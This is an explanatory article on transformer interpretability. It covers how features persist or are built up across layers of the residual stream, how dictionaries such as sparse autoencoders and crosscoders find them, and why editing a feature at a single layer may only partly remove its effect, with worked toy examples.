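# Features carried along the residual stream and features computed across many layers

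## How does a transformer store and pass on a feature?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, search these numbers for features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as that the text is in French or that a noun is plural.

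The same feature often appears at many consecutive layers. One layer may have added it and later layers left it unchanged, or several layers may each have computed part of it. To predict the effect of changing the feature, we need to know which happened, and that depends on how layers store what they compute.

### The residual sum

Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network of its own) works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream and described the blocks as reading from it and writing to it. A block reads when its input depends on what is in the stream, and it writes when it adds to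 the stream. If xₖ is the vector at one token position after layer k, then

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where aₖ is the output of the attention block and mₖ that of the MLP, which takes its input after attention has made its addition. The same rule gives xₖ₋₁ in terms of xₖ₋₂, and so on down to the token embedding e, the vector with which the model starts for that token:

xₖ = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

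So the final vector is the embedding plus every write that any layer made at that position.

To get from this sum to a feature, one needs a way to measure the feature in a vector. The usual assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction d in the space of activations (the model's internal vectors), and that the projection of the vector on d measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction describes well. Where it does hold, and if d has length one, projecting the sum gives

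d·xₖ = d·e + (d·a₁ + d·m₁) + … + (d·aₖ + d·mₖ)

The left side is the feature's value after layer k, and each term on the right is one block's contribution to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) applies the same split at the end of the model. It replaces d with the direction that raises the score of a particular next word, so each term is the amount one block directly adds to that word's score.

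A toy stream with only two dimensions shows the bookkeeping. Let d = (0.6, 0.8), and let the model have two layers.

| Write | Vector | Contribution along d | Feature's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1 attention | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Layer 1 MLP | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Layer 2 attention | (4, −3) | 0 | 6.4 |
| Layer 2 MLP | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | 7.4 |

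The first layer's MLP supplies most of the feature's value. The second layer's attention block writes an equally long vector, but at a right angle to d, so the value does not change. The small contributions are harder to interpret. Models appear to represent more features than the stream has dimensions, which is known as superposition, so feature directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. A write for some other feature will therefore usually have a small component along d too. The 1.0 from the second MLP could serve to reinforce the feature or be a by-product of something unrelated, and the table alone is not enough to tell which.

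### Why a write stays, and what can happen to it

In the update rule, xₖ₋₁ enters xₖ with a weight of one, so nothing decays. A feature written at layer 3 keeps its value at layer 20 if no block in between writes along its direction, and the block at layer 20 can read it as directly as the one at layer 4. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights shows how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. The paper *Talking Heads* traces such channels in two trained models, where earlier layers write features into a small subspace of the stream and later layers read them out. In GPT-2, one such subspace has three dimensions.

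That is the default. Three things complicate it.

In most modern models, each block normalises the residual stream before using it, rescaling the vector to a standard size. A feature's effect on the block therefore depends on its value relative to the length of the whole vector, which tends to grow. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the stream gets longer when a block adds a vector that is at a right angle to it or points partly the same way. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the simplest case. If L independent vectors of length one are added together, the expected squared length of their sum is L, so the sum has a length of about √L. After 64 such additions, the stream is about eight times as long as any one of the added vectors. A new vector would need a length of about eight to overwrite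 what is there, and the same paper reports that outputs do grow with depth in practice.

The toy example shows the same effect. Between layer 1 and layer 2, the feature's value rises from 6.4 to 7.4, but the length of the vector rises from 6.95 to 9.34. Divided by that length, the feature falls from 0.92 to 0.79, so a later block receives less of it even though its raw value has grown. This need not weaken the feature's influence, because training can give later blocks larger weights along that direction. But a feature's raw projection is a different quantity from its effect on the blocks that read it, and a constant raw value across twenty layers does not mean that those blocks receive a constant signal.

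Some designers now shrink the residual stream on purpose. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that scales the stream down by the square root of the number of blocks that have written to it, so an old write shrinks in absolute size as well as relative to the rest of the stream.

A later block can overwrite a feature by reading it and writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in the weights. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) mostly attend to their own position and write back a reversed copy of what they read. They suggested that these components free up space in the stream, or delete information only under certain conditions. The evidence was tentative because weights show what a component could do, not how often it does it.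 Exact deletion is also difficult for a block that receives a normalised vector. To cancel the value of 6.4 in the example, the block has to write −6.4 along d, but its input contains only the normalised value, 0.92.

**Copying.** An attention head takes a weighted sum of the vectors at positions up to the current one, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. This can copy a feature from one word to many later words. The matrix may also put the copy along a different direction from the original. Each copy is in a separate stream, so later changes to the original don't alter it.

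Two large open models from 2026 no longer use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel streams per token, which it mixes at every step. The mixing matrix has non-negative entries, and each row and column adds up to one, so mixing can move an earlier write between streams but cannot change its total across them. Each block receives a weighted combination of the streams, with weights that vary with the input. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed weight of one on each earlier output with a learned weight that depends on the input and on the layer doing the reading. A feature written at layer 3 may therefore reach layer 10 at full strength but barely reach layer 11. Kimi says its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, uses this method. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability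 techniques assume a single stream, so findings from plain-sum models may not hold for models like these.

### Finding features: three kinds of dictionary

If researchers can label a property in advance, they can find its direction d by comparing the model's activations on texts with and without that property. To find features without labels, they train a dictionary, an auxiliary network that expresses the model's activations in terms of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once.

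A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** works on the vectors at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 12. It turns each vector into a short list of active features with their strengths, then rebuilds the vector as the sum of those features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Its features belong to that one place, so SAEs trained at twenty layers will tend to list a feature that persists across those layers twenty times.

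*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. Two features are present across five layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three of those layers. An ideal description has three features, but separate SAEs for each layer find thirteen, and most of the causal links between them only connect a feature at one layer to the same feature at the next.

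A **crosscoder** is meant to describe a model's activations more briefly by using one set of features for several layers. It takes the activations of those layers together, computes a single strength for each feature, and reconstructs every layer's activations from these strengths. Each feature has a separate direction for each layer, so the crosscoder can represent it as a single feature even if its direction changes with depth.

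A **cross-layer transcoder (CLT)** reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It therefore models what MLPs write, whereas an SAE or crosscoder trained on the residual stream models the accumulated total. If one MLP writes a feature and no other block changes it, the feature is part of only that MLP's output but remains in the stream at every later layer.

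### Changing a feature at one layer

Finding a feature's direction shows that the feature can be detected. To learn what the model does with the feature, researchers change it and observe the result. They commonly do this in one of four ways, each a small edit to the vector x. The last column shows each edit applied to the toy stream after layer 1, where the feature's value is 6.4.

| Intervention | New vector | New value |
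|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | x − (d·x)d | 0 |
| Add an amount, here 2 | x + 2d | 8.4 |
| Fix it at a value, here 3 | x + (3 − d·x)d | 3 |
| Swap in its value from another input x′, here 1.5 | x + (d·x′ − d·x)d | 1.5 |

Removing a feature sets its projection to zero, which is not always a neutral value. If the projection is around 2 when the property is absent, zero is unusual, which is one reason to fix the feature at its average or swap in a value from a real input instead. Researchers also zero or swap the whole vector, which is cruder. Peng and colleagues do both with entire streams.

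Editing at one layer means running the model as usual up to layer k, changing xₖ at one or more token positions, and letting the remaining layers compute from the result. Apart from the edit itself, the writes of layers 1 to k stay the same, as do the model's weights and any copies that attention has already placed at unedited positions. Everything computed after layer k may change.

The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the effect of an edit is not easy to predict, even though the stream is additive. The sum of writes is exact for any one run of the model, but each later write is a nonlinear function of the stream it reads, so an edit at layer k changes the terms of the sum as well as the total. Normalisation alone is enough to cause this. In the toy model, removing the feature after layer 1 shortens the vector from 6.95 to 2.7, so after normalisation the next block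 receives what remains at more than twice its former size. The effect is still present, but far milder, when the vector has thousands of dimensions and the feature makes up a small part of it.

What the sum does provide is an exact way to divide up the outcome. If the edit adds a vector v after layer k, then at any later layer

change in the feature's value = d·v + the change in every later write's contribution along d

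The d·v term is the edit carried forward. The rest depends on how the later layers respond. Suppose again that someone removes the feature after layer 1 of the toy model. If the second MLP wrote its 1.0 independently of the feature, the value after layer 2 is 1.0. If it wrote that amount because it read the feature, the value is 0. If it writes more when the feature is missing, the value could be 4. All of these cases produce the same table in the unedited model.

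Most explanations of a model are about a variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, but the feature at any one layer and position may carry only part of the information about that variable. If a feature is visible at twenty layers, what effect does changing it at just one layer have?

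## What is the difference between a carried feature and one built across layers?

The difference depends on how the feature became visible at multiple layers. This can happen in at least five ways, which differ in what the later layers read and write. The table uses a feature for "this text is in French" as an example and assumes that an early layer makes the first contribution.

| Structure | Early layer | Later layers | Later writes if the early one were missing |
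|---|---|---|---|
| Carried feature | Reads the words, writes "French" | Write nothing along "French", though they may read it | Still nothing |
| Parallel build-up | Reads the words, writes part of "French" | Also read the words, write further parts of "French" | Unchanged |
| Amplification | Reads the words, writes "French" weakly | Read "French", write more of it | Smaller or gone |
| Multi-step computation | Reads the words, writes "French" | Read "French" and "a quotation is about to open", write "the next token is «" | Smaller or gone |
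| Restoring write | Reads the words, writes "French" | Read the words and "French" itself, write "French" when it is weak or missing | Larger |

Parallel build-up is also called cross-layer superposition. A single MLP usually represents a feature with a combination of its neurons, but in cross-layer superposition the combination includes neurons from several MLPs. A trained model can mix the five structures, for example by carrying a feature for ten layers and then amplifying it.

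Recording a model's activations on ordinary text is not enough to tell these structures apart. Let u be the evidence for French in the words. Suppose the early layer contributes c₁ = a·u to the feature, and a later layer contributes

c₂ = b·u + g·c₁

where b is how strongly the later layer responds to the words and g how strongly it responds to the feature. If b and g are both zero, the feature is carried. If only g is zero, the two layers work in parallel. A positive g with b at zero is amplification, and a negative g means that the later layer writes more when the feature is weaker, which is a restoring write. Multi-step computation fits the same equation if c₁ and c₂ measure two different features.

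Substituting for c₁ gives c₂ = (b + a·g)·u, so a layer that reads only the words, with strength b + a·g, would make the same contribution on every text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the same substitution to show that two systems of equations can imply all the same correlations but different results when someone sets the middle variable. In its simplest example, low pressure causes both a barometer's needle to fall and a storm, so the two go together, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm. Parallel contributions to a feature are correlated in the same way.

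The most awkward case is a = b = 1 and g = −1, which makes c₂ = u − c₁. On ordinary text c₁ equals u, so c₂ is always zero. The feature looks carried, although a later layer would write it again in full if it were missing. To find g, researchers have to change c₁ and see whether c₂ changes, or work g out from the weights, which is hard because real layers are nonlinear.

### Two layers side by side

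Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders with two motivating cases, and the difference between them is easy to miss because a crosscoder simplifies both. One concerns adjacent layers, which they describe as "almost parallel branches". If f₁ and f₂ are the functions that two consecutive layers compute, then

x₂ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀))

Without the f₁(x₀) inside f₂, this would be x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀), which is the same as one layer of twice the width. The word "almost" refers to that inner term, through which the first layer can influence the second. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model with more layers than its computation has steps might naturally split one step over two layers. They give this as a reason to expect parallel build-up, but no evidence that it is common. Two layers can also work in parallel for one feature and not for another. For example, the second layer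 may make no use of what the first wrote about French but depend heavily on what it wrote about grammar.

The earlier example, where three features take up thirteen entries in separate dictionaries, illustrates the other case. Features 1 and 2 are present from layer L onwards, and the MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, for example with an AND. The graph connecting the thirteen entries has fourteen arrows. Only four run from features 1 and 2 to feature 3, and the other ten connect a feature to itself one layer later. An ideal crosscoder needs three entries and two arrows.

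In this example, features 1 and 2 are carried, but two MLPs contribute to feature 3. If the MLP at L+3 reads only features 1 and 2, that is parallel build-up. If it also reads what the MLP at L+2 wrote of feature 3, part of its contribution is amplification. The thirteen-entry graph doesn't distinguish these cases. It has an arrow from feature 3 at L+2 to feature 3 at L+3 in both, because the residual stream alone makes the later value depend on the earlier one. The three-entry graph is easier to understand, but it has no such arrow, so it leaves out the connection needed to tell the two cases apart.

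### A network that spreads its ANDs over every layer

A network with hand-set weights gives a pure example of parallel build-up. It must take m yes/no inputs, only a few of which are on at once, and compute the AND of every pair. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair. The neuron for inputs A and B computes ReLU(A + B − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result is 1 only when both inputs are on. For 1,000 inputs, this method takes 499,500 neurons.

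*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a construction in which pairs of inputs share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it is active when at least two inputs in its subset are on. Averaging all the neurons that connect to both A and B gives a readout of "A and B". Each of these neurons also responds to other pairs, but few of them respond to any given one, so the errors mostly average out.

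For a fixed error, the number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. This describes the growth for very large m. The power is eight, so for 1,000 inputs log⁸ m is already about 5 million, ten times the number of neurons the obvious method needs. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough MLP with random weights contains all the pairwise ANDs in readable form, which suggests that training would not have to find a very special arrangement.

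Their neurons all belong to one MLP, but the method also works with each neuron in a random layer if the residual stream is divided into two orthogonal subspaces, one for inputs and one for outputs. Every neuron reads from the input subspace and writes to the output subspace, so no MLP reads what another has written. The final sum is the same as if all the neurons were in one wide MLP. This assumes the network does not normalise the stream. With normalisation, the growing outputs would shrink the inputs that later layers receive, and the layers would no longer be fully independent.

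Suppose the network has six layers and twelve of its neurons connect to both A and B. Each writes one-twelfth of its activation along the direction for "A and B". The chance that all twelve end up in the same layer is about 1 in 360 million. The arrangement below is more typical. One of the twelve, in layer 1, also connects to a third input, C.

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
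| Neurons in this layer that connect to A and B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Value of "A and B" when A and B are on | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Value of "A and B" when A and C are on | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The correct pair gives a value three times as large as the wrong pair after layer 1, and twelve times as large after the last layer. A dictionary trained on the stream at an early layer would therefore capture a weak and unreliable version of the feature. Looking at the MLPs one at a time would not help much either, because the neurons that together compute this AND are spread across five layers.

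A feature like this also needs something to read it. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task, adds a trainable readout layer to stand in for later layers that use many of the ANDs. In the spread-out network, a readout layer after layer 6 would receive the full value, while one right after layer 3 would receive a third of it.

No one knows how many features a real model could hold in this way. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguished features that persist from features that several layers form jointly, and found no published limit on how many of the jointly formed features a model can hold. Hänni and colleagues' neuron count applies to the spread-out network only because that network's layers cannot interact.

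### Does a new direction mean a new feature?

Parallel build-up and multi-step computation both involve several layers. One proposed quick test for telling them apart compares the directions the layers write along. If an early layer's direction is nearly orthogonal to a later layer's, the early layer cannot be adding to the later layer's feature. It must have computed an intermediate result, which the later layer then turned into something else.

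The test works for the examples so far. In the AND network, all layers write "A and B" along one direction. In the French example, "French" and "the next token is «" would probably have quite different directions.

The test fails when a layer only copies a feature from one direction to another. Suppose an MLP reads "French" along one direction and writes the same value along a perpendicular one. The test would count this as a multi-step computation, although the MLP has computed nothing new.

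Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Some features were present only before the MLP, some only in its output, and some in both. For features present in both, the two directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that MLPs seem to pass on many features without nonlinear changes but along a different direction. This crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both places, so it could hide a small change in what the feature responds to. Even so, the evidence is enough to show that a new direction does not prove a feature is new.

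The test can also fail in the opposite way. In the same experiment, one feature in the MLP's output was active on words that express uniqueness. Its strongest inputs were narrower features for particular words, such as "special" and "exceptional", in particular contexts. The general feature differs from each of the narrow ones, but their meanings are close and their directions may well overlap.

A better way to distinguish carried features from built ones is to examine how a feature's later value depends on its earlier one. In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) fit a linear map that predicts the residual stream at a later layer from the stream at an earlier one. If the prediction closely matches a feature's true value, they count the feature as transported. Otherwise, they count it as synthesised by later nonlinear computation. A relayed feature passes this test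 even though its direction has changed.

Szablewski and Masiak point out that their maps cannot distinguish a transported feature from a linear combination of earlier features. The uniqueness feature may be such a combination. Only one word occupies each position, so "any of these words" is the sum of the narrow features, and a linear map could predict it. The AND network's feature would also count as transported from layer 3, although later layers write two-thirds of it. Its value after layer 3 is a third of its final value, so multiplying by three gives a good prediction when the interference is small.

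Breaking the connection between the two layers does not distinguish a relay from a multi-step computation either, because the later write disappears in both. They differ in the function that the later layer computes. In a relay, the later value depends only on the earlier feature, while the multi-step feature "the next token is «" also requires that a quotation is about to open.

### When are copies at several layers one variable?

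If an MLP relays "French" along a new direction, it is unclear whether the model has one French feature or two. Researchers have used different criteria to decide, and these can give different answers for the same feature.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, trained a single dictionary on all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, so a feature counts as the same at two layers if it has the same direction. One of their features is active on the word "left" in all its senses at layer 0. At layer 2, most of its strongest activations are for the sense of leaving, and at layer 4 all of them are. At layer 4, the feature's strength alone identified "left" as a verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, slightly above the 96.3% of a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The direction stayed the same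 while its meaning narrowed from a word to one sense of that word, so removing the feature at layer 0 would be a different experiment from removing it at layer 4.

Crosscoders instead treat features at two layers as the same if the same inputs activate them. By this criterion, the "left" feature of Yun and colleagues is at least two features, and a relayed feature is one. This seems right for both, but the criterion ignores how each layer's value was produced. In the AND network, the values at the six layers stay in nearly fixed proportion, so a crosscoder could describe them as a single feature that gets stronger with depth. Lindsey and colleagues saw features form gradually like this in a trained model. They noted that the pattern fits either cross-layer superposition or a feature that one layer produces and the next amplifies.

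The remaining option is to group copies by causal role, treating them as one variable if they have the same causes and effects. Applied strictly, this rule would never group copies from different layers, because a block at layer 6 cannot read the stream at layer 9. A workable version must specify which differences in causes and effects can be left out of an explanation.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a detailed causal model and the explanation as a simpler one with fewer variables. An alignment between the two gives each variable in the explanation its own non-overlapping group of network quantities and a rule for computing the variable's value from that group. The remaining quantities are not part of the explanation. The quantities can be directions instead of single neurons, because the method allows a change of coordinates first. The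 explanation is a correct abstraction if changing the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the change and then applying it to the explanation.

Only some changes to the network can be translated into changes to the explanation. If only blocks after layer 6 of the AND network read "A and B", the variable's group consists of the six layers' contributions. Each contribution is either zero or its normal amount, and the variable's value is their sum. Removing the feature from the stream after layer 1 cancels the first contribution, so the sum can be anything from 0 to 9 twelfths, depending on the others. This edit restricts the variable's possible values without setting it to one of them, so nothing in the explanation corresponds to it.

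The result changes under a coarser explanation, in which the variable is true if the sum is at least one half and false otherwise. After the same edit, both values are still possible, so the edit translates to no intervention. Removing the feature after layer 4 leaves at most 4 twelfths, which makes the variable false whatever the inputs are, so this edit translates to a complete intervention. But the coarser explanation is correct only if the blocks that read the feature respond to whether it reaches one half and not to its exact value.

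A carried feature raises a different problem. Suppose "French" is present after layers 5 to 9. If all five copies are grouped into one variable that has a value only when they agree, removing the feature after layer 7 leaves the variable without a value, because the copies after layers 5 and 6 are still present and the later ones are not. If the variable is instead only the copy after layer 7, the same edit sets it completely. But the explanation then needs extra arrows from the words to the output that bypass the variable, because layers 6 and 7 read "French" before the edit.

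Treating a feature's copies at different layers as one variable can create a loop in the explanation. Suppose one layer reads "French" and writes a feature for French grammar, and a later layer reads the grammar feature and writes more "French". The two variables then cause each other in the explanation, although the network has no loop because later layers cannot affect earlier ones. Geiger and colleagues allow for such loops, but keeping the early and late versions of "French" as separate variables is clearer when the order matters.

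Few explanations of a trained model will be exactly correct, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version, which measures how closely the two routes agree over a chosen set of interventions. That set contains only interventions that can be translated, so an explanation could score well when researchers swap a whole group at once and still make no prediction about an edit at one layer.

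### Some of the parts, or some of the copies

The same distinction appears in the philosophy of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions, from James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, for an intervention on X meant to reveal X's effect on Y. The intervention must fully determine X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Its own causes must not affect Y by another route. It must leave all other causes of Y unchanged, except those that lie between X and Y.

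Let X be the value of the "French" feature after layer 7. Removing the feature, fixing its value or swapping in a value from another text all determine X. Adding an amount does not, because the result still depends on what earlier layers wrote. The rule that an edit must affect later computation only through X is harder to satisfy, because the edit also changes any features whose directions overlap with this one and, through normalisation, slightly rescales the rest. If those side effects are small, a single-layer edit is a good intervention on X. This holds even if layer 8 writes the feature back, since that write is one of X's effects.

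The same edit is a poor intervention on "French" when "French" is treated as a variable with copies at several layers, because the earlier copies keep the values that the words gave them. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, argues that an intervention on a variable made up of lower-level quantities changes those quantities at the same time, to fit the variable's new value. Requiring them to stay fixed would imply that higher-level variables never cause anything. By this standard, setting "French" to absent means changing all the quantities that make it up, and an edit that changes only some of them intervenes on only part of the variable.

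A partial version can consist of some of the parts that add up to the variable, as in the AND network. The effect of an edit can then depend on which parts it removed. Similarly, two drugs can lower total cholesterol by the same amount but affect the heart differently because one lowers LDL and the other lowers HDL. In the AND network, a reader after layer 6 receives only the sum, so any two edits that lower the sum equally have the same effect on it. For a reader right after layer 3, removing layer 4's contribution makes no difference, but removing layer 1's takes away three-quarters of what it would have received.

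A partial version of the variable can also consist of only some of its copies at successive layers. Each copy of a carried feature has the whole value, so removing "French" after layer 7 leaves none of it for later blocks, unless some layer writes it again. But the blocks of layers 6 and 7 have already read it at full strength, and what they wrote in response is still in the stream.

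## Which of these cases makes a single-layer intervention partial?

Removing a feature after one layer may not remove its influence, because later layers may write it again without relying on what was removed, and earlier layers may already have read it. A small linear model shows how much each of these matters for carried features, parallel build-up, amplification and restoring writes. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe a trained network.

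### One feature in a linear model

Let aₖ now stand for the feature's value after layer k on a given text. Each layer updates it by the rule

aₖ = aₖ₋₁ + bₖ + gₖ·aₖ₋₁

The layer adds gₖ times the feature's current value, aₖ₋₁, plus an amount bₖ that doesn't depend on that value, so the new value is aₖ = (1 + gₖ)·aₖ₋₁ + bₖ. When bₖ = 0, a layer with gₖ = 1 doubles the feature, and one with gₖ = −½ halves it.

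Now remove the feature after layer m, which sets aₘ to zero. The next layer finds nothing to respond to, so the value becomes bₘ₊₁. The layer after that multiplies this by 1 + gₘ₊₂ and adds bₘ₊₂. Repeating the step up to some later layer n gives

value left after layer n = the sum, over k from m+1 to n, of bₖ × (1 + gₖ₊₁) × (1 + gₖ₊₂) × … × (1 + gₙ)

The last term is just bₙ, since no later layer acts on it. Every term starts with an independent write from a layer after the edit. Responses can enlarge or shrink those terms, but if all the later b's are zero, nothing is restored.

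The table applies this to four layers, starting from zero. All four features normally end at 8, and the edit removes each one after layer 2.

| Case | b, layers 1–4 | g, layers 2–4 | Normal values | Final value after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| Parallel | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 |
| Amplified | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0 |
| Restored | 8, 4, 4, 4 | −½ | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 6 |

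In the restored case, each later layer writes half of any shortfall from 8. This is (8 − aₖ₋₁)/2, or 4 − ½·aₖ₋₁, which explains the 4 and the −½. On a normal run, aₖ₋₁ is 8, so the two terms cancel and the layer writes nothing. After the removal, the shortfall at layer 3 is 8, so layer 3 writes 4. The shortfall at layer 4 is then 4, so layer 4 writes 2.

Layers 1 to 4 add 1, 1, 2 and 4 to the amplified feature. Layers 3 and 4 supply three-quarters of its final value, yet removing it after layer 2 leaves nothing, because those layers only scale up the value already present. They supply just half of the parallel feature, but that half remains after the same removal. So the amount each layer adds does not predict how much of a feature a removal will eliminate.

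The feature's normal values don't distinguish the carried feature from the restored one, because they are identical in both cases. Removing the feature at one layer eliminates all of the carried feature but only a quarter of the restored one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) cites the risk that later layers will write the feature back as the reason for removing a direction at all 80 layers of a language model instead of at one.

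Removal can't distinguish the carried feature from the amplified one, since both end at zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a similar ambiguity in experiments that swap activations between two runs. Component A may affect the model's output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A and boosts the signal. Swapping A's output gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which the swapped output reaches only one chosen later component.

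### What earlier layers have already read

The final value matters only to components that read the feature at the end. Suppose instead that one component reads the feature after each of the four layers, that all four components are equally sensitive to it, and that the feature's total effect is the sum of the values they read. Without an edit, that total is 32 for the carried and restored features, 20 for the parallel one and 15 for the amplified one. The surviving share is the fraction of the total that remains after an edit.

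| Removed after layer | Carried | Parallel | Amplified | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 53% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 7% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 63% |
| 4 | 75% | 60% | 47% | 75% |

Removing the carried and amplified features after layer 1 eliminates them. No removal at a single layer reduces the parallel feature below 40% or the restored feature below 53%.

For the carried feature, only earlier reads let part of the effect survive. An edit after layer 3 makes the final value zero, but half of the effect remains because the first two readers have each received the full 8. For the parallel feature, both earlier reads and later writes let part of the effect survive. Removing it after layer 2 leaves 8 of the 20, with 2 from the first reader's earlier read and 6 from later writes. Removing it after layer 3 also leaves 8, but with 6 from earlier reads and 2 from later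 writes. Moving the edit to an earlier layer reduces the part due to earlier reads and increases the part due to later writes.

The best layer for an edit therefore depends on what the researcher measures. Removing the restored feature at layer 4 instead of layer 1 lowers its final value from 7 to 0 but raises its surviving effect from 53% to 75%. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed a concept's direction at one of several candidate layers and measured only how well the final layer still separated texts with and without the concept. The deepest candidate worked best in 40 of 42 cases. The paper notes that an edit close to the point of measurement leaves fewer layers to rebuild the concept, so the result is not evidence that the deepest layer is where the concept has its effect.

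An edit can also come too early. If layer 3 writes a feature that later layers carry, its values after layers 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 8, 8, and removing it after layer 2 changes nothing. In the formula, the original write then counts as a later independent write. The term "carried" describes a feature only after it is written, so it doesn't imply that an earlier edit would remove the feature.

A trained network shows both mistakes in timing. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies Laya, a 28-layer network that picks one of several options, each with a name and a description. Laya has a marker token in front of each option and computes the option's score there. Its tokens can attend to later positions, unlike those in the models discussed so far, so a marker can read the name that follows it. Khan and colleagues moved the names to the wrong descriptions, which misled the network. They then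 copied vectors from a run with the correct names into the misled run, one layer at a time. The table gives the share of the correct option's lead that each copy restored, on the two sets of categories they used to select components.

| Vectors copied | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tokens | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
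| Marker tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names, markers and descriptions | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Correcting the names works only until about layer 15, because by then their information has moved to the markers. Correcting the markers before layer 13 has almost no effect, because they later receive information from the wrong names. Correcting all of these tokens together works at every layer in the table. The edits replaced whole vectors, so they show when the information moves but not which direction it moves along.

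The same loss of effect occurs at a single position. Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" partly by adding numbers in layer 18. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the small subspace that carries the starting month at the last token and swapped its contents between questions. When they made the swap just before the layer-18 MLP, the model gave the answer for the swapped-in month in more than 95% of cases. When they made it just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower. They interpret this as a sign that the model has begun to compute the answer. At the month's own token, they could still recover the months' circular arrangement across the layers, so a feature can remain detectable long after editing it has stopped being useful.

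Earlier reads do not always matter for the output. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines networks that run the same layers several times. In one of them, Huginn, removing a concept's direction left 17 of 28 answers unchanged, whether it was removed in only the last window of layers or in every window. In the linear model, this would correspond to the early readers having little or no weight, so a late removal would work as well as an early one. The equal weights in the table are an assumption that researchers would have to check for each feature.

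### Why adding works when removing does not

Now add 8 to each feature after layer 2 instead of removing it.

| Case | Normal final value | After removal | After adding 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Parallel | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Amplified | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Restored | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Adding a feature at a single layer raises its final value in all four cases, including the restored one, where removal mostly fails. The result is the same for the carried and parallel features, although removal eliminates only one of them. If adding a feature produces the expected behaviour, then later layers can respond to it, but removing it at the same layer might not eliminate it completely.

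Both edits travel through the later layers in the same way. The change made after layer m reaches layer n multiplied by P = (1 + gₘ₊₁) × … × (1 + gₙ). This pass-through is 1 for the carried and parallel features, 4 for the amplified one and ¼ for the restored one. Removal is the addition of −aₘ, so

value left after removal = aₙ − P·aₘ

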